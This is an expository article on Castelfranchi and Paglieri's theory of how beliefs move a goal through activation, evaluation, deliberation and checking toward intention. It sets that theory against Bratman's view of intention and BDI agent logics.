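# Castelfranchi and Paglieri's theory of belief-based goal processing

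## Beliefs, desires and intentions, and the question the paper asks

Belief-based goal processing is a theory of how an agent, human or artificial, comes to intend something it at first only wanted. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, of the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, set it out in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007). The paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, in an issue on the role of beliefs in cognitive change. Paglieri (2007) introduced the issue in *Changing minds*. The other articles in the issue deal with the logic of belief change, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and how people switch rules on a balance-scale task.

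Castelfranchi and Paglieri studied a different kind of change, in which a want becomes an intention. A person can want something for years without ever intending to get it, and they asked which beliefs she must have, or lack, before she can form the intention. They answered with a sequence of four stages. They also argued that intentions consist of goals and beliefs, which goes against an established way of thinking about agents.

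### The BDI model and Bratman's view of intention

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a way to describe or build agents with these three kinds of mental state. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are states of affairs it would like, and intentions are what it has settled on. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, repeat an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason. A traveller would like a nap but intends to catch a plane. From her beliefs about the departure time and the road to the airport, she concludes that she cannot have both. She gives up the nap because she has already settled on the plane, even though the nap may well be what she feels like most at that moment.

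The American philosopher Michael Bratman supplied the model's philosophical basis in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Most philosophical theories had treated an intention as a combination of belief and desire, such as a strong desire together with the belief that one will act on it. Bratman held that intentions are "distinctive states of mind, on a par with beliefs and desires". Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) criticized that phrase in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, a talk they gave in Trento the year before their paper came out.

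Bratman's case rests on what intentions do. A desire may influence conduct, while an intention controls it. People also tend to stick with their intentions rather than reopen them whenever a new consideration turns up. Intentions shape later reasoning too. The traveller who has decided to fly works out when to call a taxi and turns down a lunch that would clash with the flight, without reconsidering whether to travel. Bratman therefore thought of intentions as partial plans that the agent is committed to and fills in as the time to act approaches.

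### How the idea became a design for agents

Computer scientists had a practical reason to want something like Bratman's intentions. In a changing world, a program that recomputes its best action after every change can lose time it needs for acting, while one that runs its plan to the end regardless can act on outdated information. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued that a system can balance these risks if it stores its chosen course of action, its intention, as a separate component and reconsiders it only now and then. The system's beliefs hold information about the environment, and its desires hold the objectives and their priorities.

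In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) used formal logic to give an influential account of when such a system should drop an intention. They defined a persistent goal by three conditions: the agent has chosen that some state should hold later, it believes that the state does not hold now, and it will not abandon the choice until it believes either that the state holds or that it never will. Under this rule, the traveller keeps her goal of catching the plane until she is on board or learns that the plane has left. Cohen and Levesque also allowed a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes that some further specified condition holds.

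Their logic builds intention out of beliefs and goals ordered in time. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, instead followed Bratman in treating intention as an attitude of its own. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) represents the future as a branching tree in which each branch is a possible course of events. An agent's beliefs correspond to the trees it considers possible. Cutting a tree back to the branches the agent wants yields its goals, and cutting it back again to the branches it has committed itself to yields its intentions. The logic has a separate operator for each attitude (BEL, GOAL and INTEND) and axioms that connect the three, but it does not define intention in terms of the other two. One attraction of the scheme is that an agent need not intend the side effects it expects. For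 example, a patient who believes that a filling always brings pain can intend the filling without intending the pain.

Rao and Georgeff then distinguished agents by how tenaciously they hold on. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An open-minded agent keeps it only as long as the intended state is still one of its goals. Between these lies the single-minded agent, whose rule in symbols is:

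INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) ]

Here φ is the intended state, ◇ means "at some point", U means "until", "inevitable" means "on every branch of the future", and "optional" means "on at least one branch". So the agent keeps its intention until it believes φ, or until it no longer believes that φ is still an option. Cohen and Levesque's rule is nearly the same, except that their agent gives up when it believes success is impossible, while a single-minded agent gives up as soon as doubt stops it believing that success is possible.

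The 1995 design turned these rules into a program loop. In each cycle the program reads new events, generates options, selects some of them, adds these to its intentions and performs an action if one is due. It then deletes the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. Rao and Georgeff reported that OASIS, an air-traffic system built on this pattern, was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for overall coordination. The agent that ordered the landings was single-minded. It kept to a sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time, so a shift in the wind did not by itself trigger a new calculation.

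### Two belief rules, and why they seemed too few

Paglieri and Castelfranchi drew two rules from this tradition about how beliefs bear on what an agent intends. The first is that beliefs link means to ends. For example, the traveller takes a taxi because she wants to be at the airport and believes that a taxi will get her there. The second rule regulates commitment. An agent cannot rationally intend something that it believes is already the case or is impossible. Cohen and Levesque's condition for dropping a goal follows the same rule, since the beliefs that would stop an agent from forming an intention also release it from one it already has.

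Paglieri and Castelfranchi called this an "oversimplified typology" of the beliefs that support goals. Suppose the traveller has not yet booked, and she finds that the fare has doubled, remembers a friend's wedding on the same weekend, realises she could just as well go next month, or doubts that she could manage a journey with two changes in a language she does not speak. Any of these thoughts might keep her wish from becoming an intention, though none amounts to believing that the trip has already happened or cannot happen. The two rules also leave out the belief that made her want to travel in the first place, such as the belief that her sister has fallen ill. Paglieri and Castelfranchi wanted a list that included beliefs that activate a goal and beliefs about costs, conflicts, priorities, skills and opportunities. Boella and colleagues later drew the same contrast between Cohen and Levesque's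 two grounds for dropping an intention and the longer list from the 2007 paper.

The complaint applies more to the logics than to the programs. Cohen and Levesque's milder form of commitment leaves room for beliefs of any kind but does not specify which ones belong there. Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent gives up an intention when it drops the corresponding goal, and their axioms do not cover why it would drop the goal. Their working systems were richer. Every stored plan has an invocation condition, which specifies the event that triggers the plan, and a precondition, which specifies the situation that must hold before the system can execute it. These two entries partly fill the roles that Castelfranchi and Paglieri assign to beliefs that activate a goal and beliefs about whether the agent can act on it. But a programmer writes them plan by plan, for one application, and each designer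 must supply the procedure for deliberating in between. Rao and Georgeff themselves defended the three attitudes as necessary but expressly not as adequate. Nobody in this line of work had offered a general account of the kinds of belief involved and the point at which each one matters.

### What counts as a goal

Such an account needs a word for what beliefs act on at every stage from first wish to action. Castelfranchi and Paglieri use "goal", and they use it more broadly than most writers do. In the 1991 logic, goals are only those desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with one another and that it believes achievable. For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, a goal is an "anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world" that can guide the agent's behaviour towards realising that state and has the function of doing so, whether or not the agent ever pursues it.

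The notion comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. A thermostat shows the basic idea. Its set point, say 20 degrees, represents a temperature that the room may not have. The thermostat compares the set point with the measured temperature, turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and turns it off when the two match. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram applied this scheme to human action in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), one of the works on which Castelfranchi and Paglieri draw. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, recalls their example of someone hammering a nail into a wall. The goal is a mental image of the nail driven in. The person compares this image with the nail as it looks now and keeps hammering until they match.

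The process runs from the goal to the action. Castelfranchi contrasts this with habits, such as a practised driver's stop at a red light. The light triggers the braking, and the driver expects the car to slow, but that expectation does not direct the movement as a goal would. If an ambulance sounds its siren behind the car, the routine no longer suffices and the driver has to form a real intention. Castelfranchi also distinguishes goals from mere functions, which are effects that reinforce a behaviour or select for it without anyone having them in mind.

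In his lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) listed the idea that goals are necessarily things to pursue among the basic misunderstandings of the word. People leave most of their goals unpursued, whereas a thermostat always acts on its set point. Someone who has the goal that tomorrow be sunny, for example, can only hope. Castelfranchi also denied that goals and desires are the same thing. He held that desires are the pleasant goals that arise within the agent, whereas a duty or a request is a goal that the agent takes on from someone else. The 2006–2007 model defines desire less strictly, as any active goal, meaning any goal that has been switched on.

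### The postulate of belief support

If an agent can have a goal without pursuing it, something must determine which goals move forward. Paglieri and Castelfranchi answer with their Postulate of Cognitive Regulation of Action, according to which a cognitive agent cannot activate, maintain, decide about, prefer, plan for or pursue a goal unless the goal is grounded in pertinent beliefs. They call these beliefs the agent's reasons and require them to justify the goal as well as support it. The second BDI rule, which lets beliefs veto an intention at the end of the process, is then one case of a much wider principle that beliefs bear on every change in a goal's status, from the moment it becomes active.

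The word "cannot" makes this a strong claim, though it is softened by allowing the grounds to be implicit. That qualification is hard to avoid because, as Castelfranchi observes in the 2022 article, a man walking to his office relies on the floor to hold him without having to think about it. But once unspoken assumptions count as beliefs, a critic will struggle to find a goal that lacks them. The postulate is best read as a decision about how to describe cognitive agents, which is justified if the resulting descriptions are useful. Castelfranchi and Paglieri offer no experiment to support it, and it is not obvious what experiment could count against it.

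Castelfranchi had been working on the idea for a decade. In *Reasons: belief support and goal dynamics* (1996), he examined the structural relation between beliefs and goals and gave supporting beliefs three roles. They support a goal's processing from its activation until the agent satisfies it or gives it up. They explain why an agent revises its goals when the environment changes or the agent goes through its own internal cycles. They also help to sort goals into types, since each type tends to rest on a characteristic set of beliefs. He also gave this structure a crucial role in rationality, as the link between its epistemic side, which concerns what to believe, and its pragmatic side, which concerns what to do. If a goal depends on certain beliefs, an agent that learns they are false has a reason to reconsider the goal.

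The 1996 article concentrates on processing out of the three jobs, and Castelfranchi presented even that part as exploratory. He wrote that he was looking for basic categories and promising directions, and would not give a complete or formal account. The 2007 paper takes up the same task of showing, step by step, how beliefs affect a goal. It is not formal either, although Castelfranchi and Paglieri meant it to have consequences for other researchers' formal models.

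## The four stages and the beliefs that decide each one

On its way to action a goal passes through activation, evaluation, deliberation and checking, and each stage gives it a new status. Some beliefs must be present for the goal to move on, and others must be absent because they would stop it. For their Trento talk in November 2006, Paglieri and Castelfranchi drew up a table of the stages that marks each type of belief with a plus or a minus sign. Rearranged, it looks like this:

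| Stage | Beliefs that must be present | Beliefs that must be absent | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | triggering, conditional | none | active |
| Evaluation | none | self-realisation, satisfaction, impossibility | pursuable |
| Deliberation | value, urgency | cost, incompatibility | chosen |
| Checking | means-end | incompetence, lack of conditions | executive |

The compact definitions of each status also come from the talk, since Paglieri and Castelfranchi kept their 2007 paper informal.

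### Activation

Motivating beliefs activate a goal. A triggering belief does this through an existing association. For example, someone who believes that there is a wasp on her arm wants it off. A conditional belief activates a goal by meeting a condition already attached to it. Suppose a woman has always wanted to be with her sister if her sister fell seriously ill. When she hears that her sister is in hospital, she starts wanting to travel.

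The talk's notation for the result is GOAL(p), where p is the state of the world the agent wants. At this point the goal doesn't commit her to anything, and it may contradict other things she wants.

Neither kind of motivating belief clearly covers a goal that someone works out as a means to another goal, such as ordering a taxi to get to the airport. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi says that such goals come from planning. If so, the belief that a taxi will get them to the airport would activate the goal of ordering one, although the table lists means-end beliefs at the end of the process.

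### Evaluation

An active goal becomes pursuable if the agent has no assessment belief about it, meaning no belief that makes pursuing it pointless:

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(p) and no assessment belief about p

The traveller would have a satisfaction belief if she thought her sister was already staying with her. She would have a self-realisation belief if she thought an ambulance would bring her sister to the local hospital tomorrow anyway. She would have an impossibility belief if she thought the ward admitted no visitors. Any one of these beliefs would leave her goal active but not pursuable.

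A goal therefore passes evaluation by default. The agent need not believe that success is possible, as long as she does not believe it is impossible. If the traveller has no idea whether the ward admits visitors, her goal is still pursuable, whereas Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would give up an intention in the same doubt. This lenient rule fits the behaviour of people who apply for jobs with no idea of their chances. It also means that an ignorant agent lets through more goals than a well-informed one.

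*Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini's 2009 course on the logic of intention, replaces the self-realisation condition with a stricter one. An agent intends p only if it believes that neither nature nor any other agent will bring p about. The 2006 definition requires only that the agent not expect p to happen by itself.

It is unclear what "impossible" means here. In his 2022 article, Castelfranchi describes a goal that has passed evaluation as "up to us", meaning that we have to act to achieve it, but the three tests don't guarantee this. Someone who wants sunshine tomorrow may believe neither that it is certain nor that it is impossible, so her goal would pass even though she can't affect the weather. The tests would exclude her goal only if "impossible" meant impossible for her to bring about. But that overlaps with incompetence, which belongs to the checking stage.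 In *Argumentation-based intention formation process*, for instance, Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and colleagues (2019) count a rescue robot's inability to carry a heavy casualty as an impossibility. The label matters because an impossibility belief reduces a goal to a mere desire, while an incompetence belief leaves it chosen.

### Deliberation

Pursuable goals compete for the agent's resources and for a place among her plans. The definition of a chosen goal has three parts:

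C-GOAL(p) = P-GOAL(p), and no cost belief about p that would prevent pursuing it, and either no incompatibility belief about p or no goal r that the agent prefers to p

Cost beliefs concern the resources the agent expects to spend on the goal. The minus sign in the table oversimplifies their effect, since nearly every goal requires some resources. Under the definition, only a prohibitive cost blocks the goal, as when the traveller finds that the fare is more than she has.

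Incompatibility beliefs come in three forms:

- Terminal incompatibility means that both goals cannot be true in the same world. The traveller cannot spend Saturday at her sister's bedside and also at a wedding in another country.
- Instrumental incompatibility means that the goals compete for resources. She can pay for the journey or for a new boiler, but not for both.
- Superfluity means that both goals are only means to the same end. If she takes the train, she has no use for a seat on the plane.

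Preference beliefs settle such conflicts. A value belief concerns how much a goal matters to the agent given her present interests, such as that seeing her sister matters more than the wedding. An urgency belief concerns when a goal will expire. The boiler can wait until winter, but Friday is her last chance to see her sister before the operation.

The table and the definition differ slightly on preference. The table marks value and urgency beliefs with a plus, as if every chosen goal needed them, but under the definition a goal without rivals needs neither. A bigger problem arises when two goals conflict and the agent prefers neither. Both meet the definition, so she has two chosen goals that she cannot both achieve. Castelfranchi later required a chosen goal to be consistent with the agent's other intentions, so she needs a further rule to break the tie. She also needs a way to weigh value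 against urgency when one goal is more valuable and the other more urgent, and the definitions do not supply one.

### Checking

The last stage concerns whether the agent can act on her choice:

E-GOAL(p) = C-GOAL(p) and no precondition belief about p

A "precondition belief" in this formula is a belief that something necessary is missing. It is an incompetence belief if the agent thinks she lacks the skills or confidence, as when the traveller doubts that she could cope with a foreign language. It is a lack-of-conditions belief if she thinks the missing thing is external, such as a circumstance, opportunity or resource, as when her passport has expired.

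Either kind of belief keeps the goal at the chosen stage without cancelling it. A future-directed intention, which is an intention to do something later, requires a chosen goal. A present-directed intention, which guides what the agent is doing now, also requires an executive goal. The traveller can therefore still intend to go next month, even with an expired passport.

The talk is inconsistent about whether an executive goal requires a means-end belief, the belief that some action or event will serve the goal. The table lists this belief as a requirement, but the written definition omits it. The definition's precondition beliefs don't tacitly cover it, because the talk classes the two kinds of belief separately. If the traveller has never thought about how to reach her sister, she has no means-end belief, but she also has no belief that she lacks the skill or the opportunity. Her goal is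 therefore executive under the definition but not under the table.

The talk's definition of intention also requires the belief that the intended action is a means to the end. But it applies this requirement to future-directed intentions too, and these do not need an executive goal. The table therefore seems to place the means-end belief one stage too late for an agent making plans for next month. The summaries by Herzig and Lorini and by Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues both follow the table in putting means-end beliefs in the fourth stage.

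Castelfranchi's wording in his 2022 article is more demanding than the 2006 definition. There, an agent with an intention believes that she knows how to achieve it or can find out, that she is able to do what it takes, and that the conditions are or will be in place. At the least, she believes that she will be in a position to try. The 2006 definition only requires that she have no beliefs to the contrary.

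In the table, the process continues after the agent acts, with the results feeding back into her beliefs and into a diagnosis of her plan. If the traveller misses her connection, she may revise what she believed about the timetable or look for the weak point in her route.

### How a change of belief demotes a goal

Beliefs give a goal diachronic support by moving it from one status to the next over time. The same beliefs also give it synchronic support, because at any given moment they remain the agent's reasons for the goal at its present status. If someone at the airport asks the traveller why she is flying, she can cite her sister's illness, the date of the operation and the flight's destination. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues required their own formal system to provide both kinds of support, which they took from the 2007 paper. Their system provides synchronic support by storing the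 reasons for each change of status.

In the talk's definitions, each status includes the conditions for all the earlier ones, so a goal keeps its status only while all those conditions still hold. A record of past reasons could explain how the goal came about, but would not by itself make anyone abandon it. If the traveller learns on the eve of her flight that the ward admits no visitors, her goal is no longer pursuable, and so no longer chosen or executive, however good her travel plans are. She still wants to see her sister, and the goal stays active.

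Other discoveries move the goal back fewer stages. If she notices that her passport has expired, the goal returns to the chosen stage. If she comes to prefer a rival goal that she cannot combine with the journey, the journey returns to the pursuable stage. Only losing the motivating belief removes the goal, such as when she learns that the patient was another woman with the same name. A goal can therefore lose its support when she gains a new belief as well as when she drops an old one.

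The formal system of Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues demotes goals in the same way. It also demotes a goal that has spent more than a set number of reasoning cycles at one status, whatever the agent believes. Without this limit, a chosen goal that never became executive could tie up resources indefinitely. The demotions based on belief follow from Paglieri and Castelfranchi's definitions, but in 2006 they had not yet worked out a theory of revision. They listed the link between belief change and the revision of intentions, which they called the "dependency corollary", as ongoing work.

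When the traveller reaches the bedside, she acquires a satisfaction belief. Under these definitions, her goal then oddly drops back to active instead of disappearing. If the hospital later moves her sister to another town, the goal becomes pursuable again without any new motivating belief. Cohen and Levesque's agent would no longer have its persistent goal after succeeding.

Shapiro and Brewka (2007), in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, worked out a logic in which an agent can return to a goal it wrongly thought impossible. They knew of no earlier system that allowed this. Their agent takes its goals from other agents' requests. In an earlier version of the logic, it kept a goal until the requester cancelled it, even if it had come to believe the goal was impossible. Shapiro and Brewka separated the list of requests from the goals the agent adopts. The agent goes through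 the list from highest to lowest priority and accepts a request if its beliefs allow for at least one course of events in which that request and all those already accepted come true. Rejected requests stay on the list. Suppose a robot drops the goal of fetching a book because it believes the library has closed for good. When it discovers its mistake, the request is still on the list, and the robot may take it up again unless a more important goal now conflicts with it. Shapiro and Brewka proved that such an agent's goals are always consistent and that it never has a goal it believes to be impossible.

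The list of requests serves the same purpose as active goals in the four-stage model, where an agent that believes a goal is impossible also keeps something it can return to. The two accounts differ in how they handle conflict. Suppose the traveller can afford any two of a journey, a boiler and a bicycle, but not all three, and prefers them in that order. Shapiro and Brewka's procedure tests the set as a whole and selects the journey and the boiler, which is the more sensible answer. Read literally, the 2006 definition selects only the journey, because the boiler is part of a conflict and she prefers another goal to it.

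They also differ over goals already achieved, which Shapiro and Brewka discuss only in a sketch of future work. In that sketch, a request stays in force as long as the agent believes that the requested state has been false ever since the last request for it. An agent that finds it was wrong about having succeeded can therefore resume, but if it did succeed and the result was later undone, it needs a new request.

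In both accounts, goals follow from beliefs. Boella and colleagues argue that goals may also affect which beliefs an agent keeps. They imagine a politician who wants to be re-elected and believes that a liberal policy and government spending each lower unemployment, and that lower unemployment leads to re-election. Someone trustworthy then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must now give up either the belief that the policy lowers unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment leads to re-election. If he gives up the second belief, he has nothing left to try. If he gives up the first, he can still raise spending, and he is no further from re-election if he turns out to be wrong. Boella and colleagues consider this choice rational and distinguish it from wishful thinking, in which he would keep trusting the policy because he wanted it to work.

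The case is awkward for synchronic support, because the politician's goal now depends on a means-end belief that he kept for the sake of that goal. The problem is limited, though, because Boella and colleagues have the agent use goals to choose between sets of beliefs only when it has no other reason to rank them.

### Whether the order is fixed

Paglieri and Castelfranchi ended their account of the stages with a list of doubts about it. One was whether the order is correct or rigid, since planning sometimes takes place before deliberation. The traveller's case supports this doubt. She cannot judge what the journey will cost until she has some idea of the route, and she cannot tell whether she can afford both the journey and the boiler until she knows that cost.

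Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues ran into the same problem when they formalised the model. Their agent looks for plans during deliberation because it needs them to detect conflicts between goals, and if it finds no plan for a goal, the goal fails at that stage. During checking, the agent reuses the belief that a plan exists. They in effect moved part of the fourth stage into the third, which suggests that the definition of a chosen goal should include at least a rough means-end belief.

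Paglieri and Castelfranchi also asked whether the stages really follow one another. They hypothesized that the model is a "sequential reconstruction of the emergent dynamics of parallel processes". A person may weigh costs, notice obstacles and recall how much she cares all at once, and the four stages would then put the result into a logical order. This makes the model easier to defend but harder to test. The definitions specify only which conditions a goal meets, not the order in which the agent checked them, so an experiment showing that people compare goals before they consider whether either is possible would not count against the model.

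### Goals and values that do not come from beliefs

Emotion raises a different doubt, because arousal may activate a goal without any belief. A defender can answer that the emotion itself depends on a belief, as fear depends on believing there is danger. In the 2022 article, Castelfranchi treats this as the standard view in cognitive psychology, but adds that the order can be reversed. A person may feel afraid and take the feeling as evidence of danger, and in a panic attack that belief then intensifies the fear. If the fear comes first, it could activate the goal of escaping before the person believes there is danger. The postulate that no goal becomes active without pertinent beliefs would then need an exception, or a very minimal notion of implicit belief.

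In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi lists emotions, desires, bodily needs, practical reasoning and the goals that people adopt from others as sources of goals. A need, unlike a desire, starts from a present discomfort caused by a lack. His later article *Intentions in the Light of Goals* (2014) likewise treats desire as only one possible origin of an intention. The 2006–2007 model was therefore too narrow in equating active goals with desires, but its later stages can stay as they are because they apply to active goals of any origin.

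Adopted goals fit the theory particularly well. In the lecture's definition, an agent adopts another's goal because she believes the other has it, and keeps it only as long as she believes this. The traveller may be bringing a book because her sister asked for it, without wanting it herself. She loses that goal when she hears that her sister no longer wants the book.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi's last doubt was whether deliberation needs value beliefs at all, or whether preferences would be enough. Unlike a bare preference, a belief about value can be mistaken, and the agent can argue for it or give it up in the face of evidence. The 2011 lecture gives both a role. Some goals have a reasoned value, which the agent derives from beliefs about what the goal leads to and what she must give up for it. Others have a felt value, which grows with the intensity of a need or an emotion and does not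 always depend on beliefs alone. By 2022 Castelfranchi described the value of a goal as a hybrid of the two, and added that success can raise it by automatic reinforcement, without any reasoning.

This is a concession, because the 2006 postulate also covers preferences. It also limits the account of how people drop goals. A smoker who learns that cigarettes don't calm her nerves has lost a reason for wanting one, but her craving may be as strong as before and can still lead her to smoke.

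## The argument that intentions are made of goals and beliefs

Castelfranchi and Paglieri distinguish intentions from goals that have survived deliberation, though the two are close. They hold that an intention combines two goals with a belief that connects them. In their 2006 talk, they called this a molecular view of intentions and contrasted it with the atomic view they found in Bratman and in BDI models, where intention is a third basic state beside belief and desire.

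### A reduction that keeps intentions

Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue that intentions exist and matter, but that they consist of goals and beliefs in a complex structure, from which their characteristic properties emerge. Their reduction is like a chemist's analysis of water into hydrogen and oxygen. The chemist still believes in water, which has properties that neither gas has alone. Other reductions eliminate what they explain, as when doctors worked out what causes epileptic seizures and had no further use for demons. To support their claim about emergence, Paglieri and Castelfranchi have to show how goals and beliefs produce the behaviour that led Bratman to treat intentions as basic.

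*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) held that intentions are "not to be reduced to clusters of desires and beliefs". Bratman's reasons included that people can settle on one of several equally attractive options, and that intentions have to fit together. For example, he could rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing he could not do both, but he could not rationally intend both. He described his case against reduction as indirect, since he would sketch a theory of intention without reduction and let the theory's plausibility count against reduction. That leaves room for a reduction that explains the same features of intentions.

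Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, argues in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) that a person has an intention if she desires some outcome, believes that she will be in a situation where a certain behaviour would make it more likely, and would start on that behaviour, without further reasoning, once she believed the situation had come. Castelfranchi and Paglieri start from more than desires and beliefs, because their chosen goals have already passed tests for cost and conflict. For example, basketball and the paper can both be active goals, but if a person prefers the paper, only the paper becomes a chosen goal.

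### The result and the action

Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe intentions as "double-faced". Each has a target, the result the agent originally wanted, and a vehicle, the action or plan meant to bring it about. They took the distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1967 separated intending *to do* something from intending *that* something be the case. For Sellars, intending that something be the case is a practical commitment only because of its tie to intending to do something. Spelled out, it means "I shall do that which is necessary to make it the case that-p".

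Paglieri and Castelfranchi turned Sellars's two kinds of intention into two parts of every intention. Castelfranchi later illustrated the point with someone who says he intends that John go to Naples. Nobody can intend another person's free action, so he actually intends to get John to go.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something or intending that something be the case is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that "I intend that p" converts easily into an intention to bring p about, while "I intend to go home" is hard to convert the other way, because "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that the speaker would be equally happy to be carried there. Others take intending-that as fundamental and read "I intend to go home" as an intention that one will get home by going home. Castelfranchi and Paglieri avoid the choice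 by requiring both parts.

The argument fits awkwardly with things people do for their own sake. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, pointed out that people do some things intentionally for no particular reason. A woman humming at her desk, for example, has no result in mind apart from the humming. One could say that her goal is to hum, much as Sinhababu allows the agent's goal to be the behaviour itself. But then the belief that humming is a means to humming adds nothing, and the intention has two parts only in form.

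### The two formulas

For a future-directed intention, the talk gives this definition:

FDI(p) iff C-GOAL(p) & C-GOAL(A) & Bel(A means for p)

In words, an agent intends to bring about p later if and only if p is a chosen goal of hers, doing A is also a chosen goal, and she believes that doing A is a means to p. For a present-directed intention, the goal of doing A must also be executive:

PDI(p) iff C-GOAL(p) & E-GOAL(A) & Bel(A means for p)

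Suppose a woman wants to be with her sister tomorrow, and the 8.10 train would take her there. Here p is being with her sister and A is catching the 8.10. By the evening before, she has chosen to go and to take the train rather than the bus, and she believes the train will get her there, so she has a future-directed intention. In the morning she stands on the platform with a ticket as the train pulls in, and she believes she has everything she needs to catch it. Catching the train is now an executive goal, and her intention is present-directed. Only the action has to reach the executive stage, presumably because skills and opportunities are needed to do something.

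The action can also be vague, as the talk expressly allows. If she has decided to go but not how to get there, A stands for whatever journey she settles on.

The second formula works only if time counts as a condition. Otherwise, if she already has her ticket the evening before and believes that nothing is missing, her goal of catching the train would be executive ten hours early. Castelfranchi's 2022 article solves this problem by distinguishing intentions "in action" from intentions "in agenda", which still lack a condition such as time, money or skill. His example is a decision, made in February, to spend Easter in Capri.

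Every executive goal is a chosen goal, so anyone who meets the second formula meets the first. The first defines intention in general, and the second picks out the intentions that are ready to be carried out.

The talk's definitions handle side effects well. A dental patient who expects pain from a filling does not intend the pain, because pain is not among her goals. A case from Bratman's 1984 article is harder. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. Bratman considers this strategy perfectly reasonable and concludes that the player cannot intend to hit both, since that would be irrational. Under the talk's definitions he intends both, because he prefers neither goal to the other and has an action he believes to be a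 means to each. Castelfranchi's later consistency requirement rules this out, but then we need an account of what the player's aim at each target is, if not an intention.

### Control of conduct and limits on planning

Bratman requires intentions to control conduct, resist revision, and shape further planning. Paglieri and Castelfranchi say that a constructive theory accounts for all three.

Control looks the easiest to explain. A goal by definition has the function of guiding behaviour, and the agent sees no obstacle to an executive goal. Bratman worried that a person's strongest desire may still not settle what they will do. Someone might want above all to go to the library at noon and still be considering a concert. Sinhababu replies that a desire together with a suitable means-end belief is what moves people to act.

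The talk's definitions do not fully answer Bratman's worry. They list beliefs that the agent has or lacks, and someone could satisfy the list while still making up her mind. The woman might prefer the train to every alternative and see no objection to it, yet still be wondering at midnight whether to go. Under the definitions, the journey is already a chosen goal. Elsewhere in their prose, however, Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe a chosen goal as one the agent has elected to pursue, and Castelfranchi's 2022 list includes her having decided to pursue it. If "chosen" includes a decision, the account captures the sense that the matter is settled, but deciding still has to be explained in terms of goals and beliefs. If it doesn't, the reduction is complete, but the agent may not have settled the matter.

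Intentions shape planning partly by leading people to look for means. The two-part structure covers this, since nobody can intend a result without at least a placeholder for the action. Intentions also rule out options. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman imagines deciding how to get from his hotel to the airport. He excludes the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, and compares only the cab and the bus for speed, convenience and cost. In the 2006 model, a goal already chosen has no such advantage over a conflicting goal.

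Sinhababu proposes that beliefs can explain this filter. Someone who intends to do something usually believes she will do it. If the woman believes she will be on a train at nine, she cannot seriously plan to have breakfast with a neighbour then, just as she cannot plan on anything else she believes will not happen. Castelfranchi and Paglieri could adopt this explanation without adding a new kind of mental state. But the belief is only as firm as the intention behind it. Sinhababu describes a woman who changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on the way to the bar, and her belief about what she will order changes each time.

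### Why stay with a choice when a rival looks better?

Suppose that on the morning of the journey a neighbour offers the woman a lift. The train and her reasons for taking it have not changed, but the car would be slightly more comfortable. The model treats the two options as incompatible because they are means to the same end. Once she prefers the car, catching the train is no longer a chosen goal, so she no longer intends to do it. A marginally better offer an hour later would make her abandon the car in the same way. Nothing in the definitions would make her stick to her decision.

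Bratman calls this the interim-report view, after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to a report on what seems best given what one now believes. On that view, an intention is exactly as stable as the reasons for it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi wanted more stability than this, since they listed inertia among the properties their theory explains. But in the same 2006 talk they left "the problem of commitment & intentional inertia" to future work, so they had not yet explained it.

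Bratman replies that reconsidering a decision takes effort. By morning the woman has told her sister which train to expect and arranged the rest of her day around it. To judge the car fairly, she would have to rework those plans, and the added comfort may not be worth the effort. It can then be reasonable for her to take the train, even though she would have chosen the car if she had reconsidered.

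People rarely calculate whether reconsidering is worthwhile, because that calculation would itself take time. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges a habit by its long-run effects, including its effects on other people. For example, friends can make plans with someone who seldom reconsiders a lunch date. But Bratman holds that a person must reconsider if changing course would obviously be better, even allowing for the time and trouble involved, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment.

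Goals and beliefs can reproduce part of this stability. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, summarises three supports that Bratman gives for stability. One is a snowball effect, in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue. For example, a ticket may already be paid for, which the model can represent through beliefs about cost. It can represent the drawbacks of switching in the same way. The effort of *reconsidering* is harder to represent, because the woman makes that effort before she knows which option she prefers.

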